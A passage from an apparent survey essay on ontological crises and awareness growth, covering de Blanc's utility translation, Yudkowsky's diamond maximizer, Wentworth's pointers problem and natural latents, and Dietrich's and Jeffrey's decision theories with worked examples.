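| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two ends of the new corridor correspond to the two ends of the old one, and the locations next to the new ends correspond to those next to the old ends. New 3 has no good counterpart because it is two steps from both ends, while every location in the old corridor was at an end or one step from an end. φ therefore divides new 3 almost equally between old 2 and old 3.

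The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them by φ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the new locations, so the agent should still stand at the right end. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer. He can just about imagine someone arguing for new location 4 because the corridor is longer than expected, but he thinks any other answer would be counterintuitive.

Even the best maps leave some error. A step to the right from new 2 leads to new 3 with certainty. To predict this through the old model, the agent translates new 2 into old 2, steps right to old 3 and translates back using φ⁻¹. This gives new 3 a probability of only 0.283 and new 4 a probability of 0.715, which adds about 1.8 bits to the total. De Blanc remarks that an agent that translates a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. That is fair for the states at the ends, but an agent that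 starts with new 3 recovers it with a probability of only 0.276.

### A goal in the middle of the corridor

De Blanc tries only the goal at the right end, but one can use his matrix to derive what would happen to other goals. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand at old 3, so that the old utilities were 0, 0, 1 and 0. Multiplying by φ picks out the row for old 3:

U∘φ = (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0).

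Under the translated goal, the agent should now go to new 4, and new 3 is almost half as good. Old 3 was both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor, new 3 is third from the left and new 4 is second from the right. The translation treats the goal as "second from the right", although nothing in the goal determined which description to use.

Suppose one programmer chose old 3 because there is a charging point two steps from the left-hand door, and another chose it because there is a charging point one step from the right-hand door. The first programmer's agent should now stand at new 3 and the second's at new 4. But both programmers wrote the same utility function for the same model, so de Blanc's method sends both agents to new 4.

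The method favors new 4 because it compares what happens after a single step. From both old 3 and new 4, one step to the right takes the agent to the right end, where it sees something different. Old 3 and new 3 are both two steps from the left end, but that similarity only appears after two steps. Comparing single steps is a sensible way to compare predictions, but it provides no information about where the charging point is.

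A better search would not remove the ambiguity. The corridor is symmetric, so if a map with locations counted from the left had the lowest error, one with them counted from the right would have the same error. The figure 0.496 is also not a sensible measure of doubt about what the programmer meant. If she were equally likely to have meant either place, new 3 and new 4 should each get a utility of 1/2. The method gives new 4 a utility of 1 because it matches each new location to the old location it most resembles, and does not estimate which new location the programmer would have chosen.

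The averaging also prevents a new state's utility from being higher than that of the best old state or lower than that of the worst. The patient described earlier should have taken medicine f only if the utility of damaged hearing was above −0.8. Her old utilities were 0 and 1, so a translated utility would have been between them, and she would have taken f however much she dreaded going deaf. De Blanc designed his method for agents that replace their models, not for those that discover an extra outcome, but a new model may well contain something worse than anything in the old one.

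De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will improve on it. The method takes too much computation for large ontologies and does not cover models with continuous states or agents whose sensors change. He also suggests another approach, in which the agent has a single model with utilities for only some of its states and must generalize to the rest.

### Diamonds and the meaning of carbon

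Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification* considers an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal looks much easier to define than human welfare, because a diamond consists of carbon atoms that each have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky gives the agent unlimited computing power, so that only the problem of defining the goal remains.

AIXI cannot have this goal. It considers every computer program that might predict its inputs. Even if the best of these programs contained a perfect model of the world, AIXI would have no general way to find the diamonds in it. Yudkowsky therefore imagines AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms, as a physicist might have in 1900. Each carbon atom has a label, and the utility function counts the ones with the right four neighbors.

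AIXI-atomic then sees the results of experiments in quantum physics. None of its hypotheses allows atoms to have parts, so its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what AIXI-atomic's webcam shows. The agent will try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do in ours.

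Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-atomic can be described equivalently as giving no credence to universes made of quarks, or as believing in them but assigning the same utility to everything that could happen there. Its choices would be the same under either description, so someone who watched it ignore our universe could not tell whether its beliefs or its values explained this. Savage and Jeffrey derive credences and utilities from preferences, but here the preferences fit both descriptions.

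A person who wanted diamonds would simply decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and writes that nobody has a candidate formula for it. That is slightly too strong, because de Blanc's U∘φ is a candidate, though only for small models whose states the programmer can list.

The diamond maximizer also has to decide what to do about carbon-14. This isotope has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two more neutrons. The old definition didn't mention neutrons because the programmers had never heard of them. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they must decide how to value a creature with some of these parts, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but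 not others, such as complex language. Two people could agree on every fact about the chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters. Using a formula to redefine "person" in terms of brain regions would therefore settle a moral question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, treats this as a puzzle about evidence. Suppose someone trains a system to translate between ontologies using only human answers to objective questions. If a correct translation depends on our values, and the system gets it right, where did it learn about our values? One participant answers that the information came from assuming that a true boundary exists. In the corridor, the corresponding assumption would be that old 3 really meant one of the two new locations. That may be true, but it doesn't tell the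 agent which one.

The agent could ask its programmers. Yudkowsky prefers this to having the agent average over the possible meanings, especially when those meanings call for different plans. In the corridor, a single question about the charging point would be enough. But the agent also has to know who its programmers are, and if it defines them as made of classical atoms, it may be unable to find them either. Yudkowsky also suggests defining diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This requires an agent that models causes, which AIXI does not do, and it can still give ambiguous results.

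Yudkowsky expects such problems to arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A realistic agent would think about an airplane's wings when it studied flight and about atoms when it studied chemistry. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning anything new about what they consist of, and its utility function would have to adapt to this change too. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), approaches the AI problem through older questions from the philosophy of science about successive theories, such as whether one reduces to another and whether the two can be compared at all.

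### How people avoid the crisis

Wei Dai (2012) argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that people, and not only badly designed machines, face an ontological crisis, which people have mostly put off. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and has a model of the world made up of coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function only accepts a list of everyday objects.

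People have learned particle physics without their goals losing meaning. According to Dai, this is because they kept their everyday model, in which the basic things are oneself, other people and inanimate matter. Their values still refer to things in that model, and they have learned to consult physics on particular occasions. This lets them care about pain without having to say which movements of particles count as pain. They can also be selfish without a physical description of themselves, because their everyday model already contains a self.

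One reader objected that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it harder to eat them. Another asked for a serious moral problem that this supposed crisis causes today, and was given the example of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain. Dai's own examples are mostly about the future. The everyday model has no obvious way to deal with a person with an enormous number of copies, or with merged minds that no longer have clear boundaries. Someone who thinks that everyone's views should have equal weight would have to decide how many people the copies count as.

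The LessWrong wiki's entry *Ontological crisis* uses loss of faith in God as its clearest human example. The believer's goals came from a particular view of the world and may no longer make sense without it. Dai thinks this is a mild case at most, because a world of people and matter is the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. In terms of awareness growth, most of the believer's old outcomes remain, and she can still rank them. Losing faith may cause more distress than learning quantum physics, but the amount of distress doesn't reliably show how much of an ontology has been lost.

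Dai also suggests that the problem may have no solution. Many people would reject a translation of their values that seemed arbitrary, and evolution may have put human world models together so haphazardly that no principled translation exists. Another reader replied that the problem has too many solutions, since many different translations would still have the robot collecting coins in its owner's house. Both worries could be right, because there may be many translations that agree with everything the robot used to do, with none better justified than the others.

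In the 2019 post *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai adds that our values may be incomplete even before we translate them. Dai can only answer "I don't know" when asked to evaluate a situation with an unimaginably large number of people. De Blanc's method would carry these gaps into the new model, because an average that includes an undefined utility is undefined.

A commenter on that post suggests that an agent could instead look for a simple decision theory in its new ontology that approximates its actions under the old one. This is attractive because an agent's actions, unlike its states, stay the same when it changes models. But it does not help in the corridor. An agent trying to reach old 3 would have taken two steps right from the left end or one step left from the right end. In the longer corridor, the same actions take it to new 3 from the left end and new 4 from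 the right.

### Whether to keep valuing what turns out to have parts

In the 2016 Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, our default should be to value that something else as we valued the original. Suppose people had valued warmth for its own sake, and scientists then showed that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks someone who despaired that there was no real warmth in the universe should instead conclude that warmth is this motion, and go on preferring summer to winter.

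Yudkowsky stresses that this is a claim about what we should value, which physics alone does not establish. But "there is really no such thing as heat" is also partly a claim about value, if it means that only a fundamental kind of warmth would have been worth wanting. A person can consistently stop caring about warmth or care about moving particles, and someone who is still confused could come to do either without contradicting herself. He appeals to her intuition that it isn't sensible to end up caring about nothing.

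This principle works best when the old concept corresponds to one thing in the new theory. If people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as a single kind of warmth, they would discover that only one of them was the motion of particles. They could value both as before or decide that they had lumped together things that deserved different attitudes, and the principle does not determine which. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on this topic for usually choosing examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The resolution is fairly obvious for warmth and for standing at the end of a corridor, but less so for carbon-14.

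When a goal refers to something that turns out not to exist, sometimes the best course is to return to what motivated the goal. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory on the idea that caloric was good. On learning that caloric didn't exist, they could look for the substance most like it, perhaps electricity, and value that. Yudkowsky thinks it would be more sensible to return to the feeling for warmth that the theory of caloric was meant to explain. De Blanc's agent can't do this, because it has a utility function but no record of why anyone chose it. It can only look for whatever in the new model most resembles the old state.

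Yudkowsky also suggests imagining what a person would have valued if she had always known the facts. This test could resolve the case of the charging point. If the programmer had known from the start that there were five locations, she would have written "new 3" or "new 4". But applying the test requires knowing her reasons, which neither model of the corridor includes.

### Values that depend on what nobody observes

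When one agent tries to serve another, the old and new ontologies belong to different minds. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes this case using latent variables, the things in an agent's model that it infers rather than observes. Our eyes register light, and we infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, and on what those variables actually are rather than on our estimates of them. For example, we want our friends to be happy, not just to look happy to us.

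An AI that ignored this difference could badly misjudge what people value. Suppose it shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but she doesn't notice it in the pictures. In another, she sees news reports of mass graves, so she ranks that world lower. The AI may conclude that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones.

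The AI should therefore aim at the things she cares about and not at her impressions of them, but those things are variables in her model, which may be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, even though there are no ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it plans with her model, but if it plans with its own, the inputs to her utility function may not exist. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. De Blanc's φ is one answer for two small models.

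Economists who model growing awareness can avoid this problem by assuming that agents observe their own utility. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø call this assumption perhaps reasonable in *Unintended Consequences*, though their results don't need it. It fits the colonial governor, who can see how many cobras there are and what he has paid in bounties. But in Wentworth's example, a person hopes that someone who disappeared ten years ago has gone on to live happily, and may never find out. The assumption also makes utility resemble one of de Blanc's percepts. An agent that can always read its own utility doesn't need to translate it when its model changes, but it then pursues the reading rather than what the reading is meant to measure.

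### What natural latents guarantee

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a result about when one agent can express another's latent variables in its own terms. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have different models of the same environment, but both models give the same probabilities for two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂. Each agent also has a latent variable that satisfies a condition called mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the variable's value is known, so the variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common.

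Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that she could work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Temperature is an example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature of both, so temperature satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one portion from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other.

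Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part holds because X₁ and X₂ share information only through Bob's variable, so his variable must contain anything that can be read off from each of them separately. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Natural Latents* adds that this half of the theorem needs the assumption that Alice's variable satisfies mediation. Otherwise it could be a constant, which is a function of anything and carries no information.

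The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about one thing given another. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

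This can help the agent that wanted a warm room. Suppose its goal was a function U of temperature. Suppose also that quantum physics agrees with the agent's old theory about two portions of the room's air and has a variable that accounts for what they have in common. Then temperature is a function f of the new variable, and the agent can use U(f(new variable)) as its utility function even if atoms are not fundamental. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could prepare for future theories by choosing concepts that are natural latents. A programmer could do the same by defining the goal in terms of temperature instead of the motion of atoms.

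The guarantee has limits even as a result about prediction. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value when computed from either observable, and the observables are otherwise independent. The models must also agree about the observables, but an agent usually changes its model because the old one made mistakes. In the corridor, the old model predicts that three steps will take the agent from the left end to the right end, and the new model predicts four. The theorem does not apply to observations where the models disagree, and the disputed goal depends on this difference.

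Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about probabilities. Its conditions and proof don't involve utilities, so it holds equally for an agent that wants the room warm, one that wants it cold and one that doesn't care. It can guarantee that a variable the agent cared about has a counterpart in the new model, but it can't identify which variable that was. For example, either of two samples from a pure batch of an unknown isotope would reveal how many protons and how many neutrons its atoms have, so both numbers are available in the new model. The diamond maximizer can now describe carbon-14 precisely, but it still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts toward its goal.

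Wentworth and Lorell still hope to apply their work to values. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), they argue that an AI that pursues human goals has to connect its own goals to the concepts in which humans express theirs, and that natural latents could show when this is possible. They call natural latents a low-level tool and expect that even everyday concepts such as cars and trees will need more complicated structures with several latent variables.

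Work on concepts closer to human values has barely begun. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, observes that Wentworth and Lorell usually illustrate their ideas with gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes a standard list of concepts for testing the mathematics, including monogamy and consciousness. Readers suggested harder ones. One doubted that "chair" is a natural concept of the same kind as "dog", because what chairs have in common is that a person can sit on them. Another proposed honesty, and a third replied that the word already contains a judgment about whether the behavior is good. On that account, people who approve of laying an ambush in war will hesitate to call it dishonest, even if they and its critics agree about everything that will happen.

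## The view that utilities and probabilities follow parallel rules

De Blanc's agent may lose all its old outcomes at once, whereas Karni and Vierø's patient keeps hers and adds a new one. Dietrich's theory, published in final form in 2018, also covers an agent who keeps some outcomes, loses others and gains new ones. He treats outcomes and states alike and concludes that a change in awareness can require an agent to revise her utilities as well as her probabilities.

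The theory describes an agent in many contexts. In each one she has a list of outcomes, a list of states and a ranking of acts, where an act assigns one of the outcomes to each state. A context can be a moment in her life or a way of presenting a choice to her. Suppose an insurer's brochure lists what a driver would gain or lose from each policy for every number of accidents from zero to ten. She then considers eleven states, and a different brochure would give her a different list. Contexts need not come in any order, so the theory applies to forgetting as well as to discovery. It covers both someone who forgets to ask how salty a dish will be and someone who cannot imagine a flavor because she has never tasted anything like it.

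Either list can be too coarse or incomplete, like the island planner's list of states. Someone who divides her possible futures into "rich" and "poor" has too coarse a list of outcomes if she also cares about her health, because "rich" could mean either rich and healthy or rich and sick. The patient who had never thought of hearing damage had an incomplete list.

Dietrich represents both defects by assuming a set of finer "objective" outcomes and states, which only the theorist needs to know about. The agent can want close friends, for example, without having any idea of the many ways to have them. Each outcome on her list is a set of objective outcomes, and an incomplete list leaves some objective outcomes out. An outcome is preserved if the same set appears on her list in both contexts.

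### What may change and what may not

Let U and P be the agent's utilities and probabilities in one context, and U′ and P′ those in another. Dietrich's rules are:

- The affine rule: U′(x) = aU(x) + b for every preserved outcome x, with a above zero.
- The proportional rule: P′(E) = kP(E) for every preserved event E, with k above zero. An event is a set of states, and it is preserved if all its states are.
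- The rule of objective probabilities: enough events have a probability that never changes.

The proportional rule corresponds to reverse Bayesianism, under which the tenant's credences changed from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48. The affine rule restricts utilities in a similar way. After the traveler hears of Reykjavik, her utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff may change from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5, but not to 1, 3 and 5, which would put Bangkok halfway between Amsterdam and Cardiff instead of three-quarters of the way.

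A ratio of probabilities involves two events, while a ratio of utility differences involves at least three outcomes. So if just two outcomes survive a change of awareness, the affine rule requires only that the agent still prefer the same one, and if just one survives, it requires nothing. The multipliers also differ in meaning, because the tenant's k of 0.8 is the credence her old states have kept, while the traveler's a of 4 and b of 1 don't measure anything about her.

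If the agent divides an outcome more finely while her states stay the same, her probabilities don't change, and if only her states change, her utilities stay the same apart from their scale. To get this result, Dietrich assumes that any list of outcomes can occur with any list of states. This assumption excludes an agent who thinks of being popular only when she also thinks of winning the lottery. It also separates his model from Karni and Vierø's, in which a new outcome automatically creates new states.

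The rule of objective probabilities is about events such as coin tosses. An agent may never have considered that a fair coin could land heads ten times in a row, but whenever she considers it, she gives it a probability of 1/1,024. There are "enough" such events if, for any small probability, some finite set of them covers every possibility without overlapping, and each has at most that probability. The possible sequences of ten tosses form such a set for a probability of 1/1,000, and longer series work for smaller probabilities. Karni and Vierø put lotteries with known probabilities into their model from the start. Dietrich instead infers from the agent's preferences which events she treats as objective risks.

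### Six axioms

Dietrich proves that an agent obeys these rules and maximizes expected utility in every context if and only if her preferences satisfy six axioms:

1. In every context, she can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
2. When she compares two acts, only the states in which their outcomes differ matter. How she conceives the other states doesn't matter either, so the comparison comes out the same in any context that preserves the states and outcomes it depends on.
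3. If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event that can affect her preferences.
4. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes, even if a change in awareness gives her new prizes to think about.
5. In every context, she prefers some act to some other act.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the possibilities so finely, by imagining coin tosses or something similar, that changing the outcome of either act in any one part would not reverse her preference. Her ranking of gambles on the tosses is the same in all contexts, and thinking about the tosses leaves her ranking of other acts alone.

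If there is only one context, these are Savage's axioms. With several contexts, the first, third and fifth apply to one context at a time, so only the other three can connect what an agent wanted before a discovery with what she wants after it.

Savage's version of the sixth axiom requires an agent to have infinitely many states in mind, which is a problem for a theory of limited awareness. Dietrich's version avoids this by allowing her a short list of states, provided she could lengthen it when necessary. For example, imagining three rolls of a die would divide each of her states into 216 parts.

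Both of the main rules depend mostly on the second axiom. Suppose two acts have the same outcome whenever it doesn't rain. The sure-thing principle already makes dry weather irrelevant to the agent's choice between them, and Dietrich adds that the choice should not depend on whether she thinks of dry weather as one state or many. He compares this addition to Karni and Vierø's axiom of awareness consistency.

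To see how the affine rule follows, suppose an agent's outcomes change but her states do not. She can describe the acts that lead only to preserved outcomes in the same way before and after the change, so by the second axiom she must rank them the same way. Her old and new utilities for those outcomes therefore represent the same ranking, so they can differ only by an affine transformation. If her states have changed too, she can no longer describe the acts in the same way. The proof then uses gambles on coin tosses, whose ranking the sixth axiom holds fixed.

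For the proportional rule, suppose the states change but the outcomes do not. The agent compares two bets with the same prizes, one on event E and one on event F, and both events are preserved. The bets differ only in preserved states, so the second axiom requires her to favor the same bet as before. Her judgments about which events are more likely therefore stay the same. Deriving ratios from these judgments again requires the sixth axiom. If three tosses of a coin divide F into eight equally likely parts, and E is as likely as three of those parts together, then the ratio of P(E) to P(F) is 3 to 8. She makes the same comparisons after the discovery, so the ratio does not change.

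### Why one scale may not be enough

For a single discovery, Karni and Vierø could choose a scale that made the agent's old and new utilities equal. Dietrich shows that this approach can fail when there are three contexts, so fixed utilities cannot always replace the affine rule.

Suppose a shop offers prizes from three catalogs. One shows bicycles and guitars, another guitars and cameras, and the third bicycles and cameras. Each kind of prize comes in a plain model and a better one. A customer thinks only about the prizes in the catalog she is reading. Call the bicycles a and b, the guitars c and d, and the cameras e and f, with the plain model first.

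| Catalog | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles and guitars | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Guitars and cameras | | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bicycles and cameras | 0 | 2 | | | 3 | 4 |

Any two catalogs have two prizes in common, and the customer always prefers the better model, so every pair of contexts satisfies the affine rule. Subtracting 2 from the utilities in the first row makes its guitar utilities match those in the second. Adding 1 to the utilities in the second row makes its camera utilities match those in the third. Halving the utilities in the third row makes its bicycle utilities match those in the first.

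No rescaling makes all three rows consistent, because an affine transformation multiplies all the gaps in a row by the same number and so preserves their ratios. In the first row, the gap between the bicycles equals the gap between the guitars. In the second, the gap between the guitars equals the gap between the cameras. On a common scale, the gap between the bicycles would therefore equal the gap between the cameras, but in the third row the bicycle gap is twice the camera gap. Dietrich concludes that there is a "genuine need for utility revision".

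The customer's choices show the conflict too. With the first catalog, she is indifferent between a coin toss for b or c and a coin toss for a or d. With the second, she is indifferent between a toss for d or e and a toss for c or f. Someone who made both judgments while considering all six prizes would also have to be indifferent between a toss for b or e and a toss for a or f. But with the third catalog, she prefers the toss for b or e. She never notices a contradiction because each judgment involves four prizes and no two catalogs share more than two. If she considered all six together, the affine rule would require her to keep all three judgments, which is impossible.

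Dietrich proves that utilities can stay fixed, given a suitable choice of scales, if all the contexts have at least two outcomes in common. This covers an agent like Karni and Vierø's patient, who adds outcomes and never loses any. One can extend the result to an agent who also loses outcomes, if no outcome returns after she loses it. Starting from her first context, one rescales the utilities in each later context to match those in the context before it. An outcome that appears in both an early context and a later one has been in every context in between, so its utility has stayed the same.

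The customer's utilities conflict because, if she reads the catalogs in order, she stops thinking about bicycles and then thinks about them again. This can easily happen when contexts are ways of presenting a choice, but it is much less clear that it happens when an agent makes a series of discoveries. For a single discovery, the affine rule requires the same thing as Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences. So Dietrich agrees with them about what a patient who learns of one new side effect should do, even though he contrasts his result with theirs.

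Probabilities can conflict in the same way. Suppose an agent considers states r and s equally likely in one context, s and t equally likely in another, and r twice as likely as t in a third. Each pair of contexts shares only one state, so the proportional rule is satisfied, but no single set of weights for r, s and t fits all three contexts. Ahn and Ergin's insurance customer cannot have this conflict, because she attaches the same weight to an event in every contract that lists it. Dietrich's rule for beliefs is weaker than theirs. One state that has a probability above zero and is shared by all the contexts is enough to rule out the conflict, whereas utilities need two shared outcomes.

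### An agent who scores outcomes by their position

Dietrich also gives an example in which an outcome's utility depends on what else is on the agent's list. The objective outcomes are the numbers from 0 up to 100, and the agent thinks of them only as intervals. She ranks the intervals on her list from lowest to highest and gives them utilities of 1, 2, and so on. If she distinguishes only 0–50 and 50–100, the utility of 50–100 is 2. If she then divides 0–50 into 0–10 and 10–50, the utility of 50–100 rises to 3.

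This change from 2 to 3 does not break the affine rule, because the interval from 50 to 100 is the only preserved outcome and adding 1 to its old utility gives the new one. Dietrich points out that the agent always satisfies the rule if she never distinguishes more than three intervals, or never more than four when her intervals cover the whole range. In both cases, any two different lists share at most two intervals, and when they share two, she always prefers the higher one.

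With five intervals she can break it. Suppose she starts with 0–20, 20–40, 40–60 and 60–100, and then divides 40–60 in two.

| | 0–20 | 20–40 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility before | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Utility after | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Before the division, she is indifferent between 20–40 for certain and a lottery with a 1/3 chance of 60–100 and a 2/3 chance of 0–20. Afterward, she is indifferent when the chance of 60–100 is only 1/4. She would therefore refuse a lottery with a 30 percent chance of 60–100 before the division and accept it afterward, although neither option involves the interval she divided. The second axiom forbids this reversal.

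The agent would satisfy the affine rule if she valued each interval by its midpoint instead. The interval from 50 to 100 would then be worth 75 whatever else was on her list. But Dietrich notes the possible objection that an agent who thinks only in intervals may have no idea of the numbers inside them, and so could not consciously work out a midpoint.

### What a coarse outcome is worth

Dietrich's rules relate preserved outcomes to each other, but not an outcome to the parts into which the agent later divides it. Suppose she divides "rich" into "very rich" and "moderately rich". Under these rules, she could have given "rich" a utility of 12 and now give the parts utilities of 10 and 6, on a scale that leaves her other utilities unchanged. She would then have valued being rich more than she now values any way of being rich that she can think of.

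Beliefs can fail to add up in the same way. Someone who thinks of war between two countries as a single possibility may consider it likely. If she instead considers each country attacking the other separately, she may find each attack so implausible that their probabilities add up to a small number. The proportional rule allows this because "war" and the two attacks are different items on her lists, although they describe the same objective event.

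A stricter version of the theory, which Dietrich calls classical, rules out both inconsistencies. A coarse event must have the same probability as its parts taken together, and a coarse outcome must have the average utility of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. If a rich person has a 0.2 chance of being very rich and a 0.8 chance of being moderately rich, then

U(rich) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

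The classical agent needs credences about outcomes as well as about states, which is unusual in Savage's framework but not in Jeffrey's. If all her utilities come from one set of objective utilities and probabilities in this way, the utility of a given outcome cannot depend on what else she has thought of, so conflicts like the one between the catalogs cannot arise.

Dietrich presents the classical agent as a benchmark and doubts that she is realistic. To calculate 6.8, she needs the utilities of being very rich and moderately rich, and he asks why someone who can use those utilities didn't think of the two possibilities in the first place. One answer is that she could have thought of them but kept her list short for simplicity. She would then have to think in detail when assigning utilities and coarsely again when choosing. Dietrich leaves open whether anyone's mind works like this. The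 answer doesn't work for someone who couldn't have imagined the finer outcomes.

London and Mohseni propose a weaker requirement, that the value an agent now gives a coarse option must equal the value she expects it to have once she has thought about it more carefully. She doesn't need to know what the parts are, and their average may turn out to be 5 or 9 rather than 6.8, as long as she did not expect to be wrong in a particular direction. But she does need probabilities for what her reflection might reveal, and someone who doesn't suspect that "rich" can be divided would not have them.

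Dietrich gives an axiom that makes probabilities classical when the agent's states leave nothing out. Under this axiom, her preferences never depend on how she describes the objective possibilities. For instance, her choice between $50 for certain and $100 if some event happens can't depend on how finely she divides the event. He considers this questionable for anyone with limited awareness, because she would have to recognize that two descriptions refer to the same event. He offers no axioms for classical utilities, though he suggests that a theorem by Ethan Bolker, which Jeffrey used in his decision theory, could be a starting point.

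### How much support the axioms give

The theorem implies that anyone who rejects the affine rule must reject at least one of the six axioms. Suppose that hearing of Reykjavik makes the traveler less interested in Bangkok, so that she is now indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 1/2 chance each of Cardiff and Amsterdam. She has then violated an axiom, but to show that she has made a mistake, one would need a separate reason to think that she ought to satisfy that axiom.

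The second axiom is the most directly relevant here, and Dietrich doesn't claim that it is the only reasonable way to extend Savage's principle. A weaker version would apply sure-thing reasoning within each context and require nothing across contexts. He says that his stronger version also requires consistent evaluation, and that people can disagree about whether this is part of the sure-thing principle. The traveler satisfies the weaker version, since her preferences are consistent within each context, both before and after she hears of Reykjavik. The parallel between beliefs and values therefore comes largely from applying the stronger version to both. It shows that the two rules fit together, but it is not evidence that a discovery should leave the relative value of old outcomes unchanged.

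In the 2016 version of the paper, Dietrich recommends first working out how a fully rational agent would revise her attitudes, and then relaxing the assumptions. The axioms suit the first step because they change Savage's theory as little as possible while letting awareness vary. But an agent with good reasons to reconsider her values after a discovery would not count as fully rational by this standard.

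Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, make a similar criticism of reverse Bayesianism. They grant that the arguments for the rule are arguably sound within its advocates' models, but deny that it is a general requirement of rationality. In their view, awareness growth replaces the whole space of possibilities and can change how even a familiar proposition relates to others, so no clear line separates the credences that a discovery affects from those it doesn't.

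This also matters for the affine rule, which applies only to preserved outcomes. In Dietrich's model, the theorist decides which outcomes are preserved by writing down the agent's lists, which Dietrich describes as a hypothesis about how she sees the world. A defender of the rule could say that the traveler used to think of Bangkok as the most exotic place she could go, and that adding Reykjavik to her list made Bangkok a different outcome. The rule would then not apply to Bangkok, so she would not have violated it. Dietrich suggests asking agents how they conceive of their options, which might help, but the traveler may not know whether she now sees Bangkok differently or just wants it less.

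## The view that beliefs and values attach to the same propositions

If the traveler is less eager to visit Bangkok after hearing of Reykjavik, Jeffrey's decision theory allows an explanation that Savage's does not. In Savage's theory, a visit to Bangkok is an outcome with a utility of its own. In Jeffrey's, "I visit Bangkok" is a proposition, and how much she wants it to be true depends on what she thinks the visit would be like. Perhaps hearing of Reykjavik reminded her how hot Bangkok would be. She would then want the visit less because one of her beliefs has changed, even if she dislikes heat no more than before.

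### Value as an average

Jeffrey's theory applies to every proposition the averaging rule that Dietrich's classical agent follows for outcomes. Write P for the agent's credences and D for her desirabilities, and suppose that A₁ to Aₙ are the different ways in which A could be true, and that no two of them can be true together. Then

D(A) = P(A₁ | A) × D(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ | A) × D(Aₙ).

The tenant's "I keep renting" could be true with a higher rent, which is worth 2, or without one, which is worth 10. Its desirability is the probability-weighted average of these values, 6.8, which is the same as its expected utility in Savage's theory. But in Jeffrey's theory the 2 is also an average, because "I keep renting and the rent goes up" could be true in many ways.

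Suppose she divides that proposition according to whether the landlord renovates. She considers the two cases equally likely and assigns them desirabilities of 5 and −1, which average 2. Then she sees scaffolding outside and raises her credence in a renovation to 0.9. The desirability of renting at a higher rent is now 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4. She minds the higher rent less, although she values a renovated apartment and an unrenovated one as she did before.

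The formula relates her attitudes to each other at a single time. If she had judged the two cases worth 5 and 3, no credences could have given an average of 2. She would have had to raise the old figure or reconsider the new ones, and the formula doesn't determine which. As with credences, she needs a further rule to connect her attitudes before a discovery with those after it.

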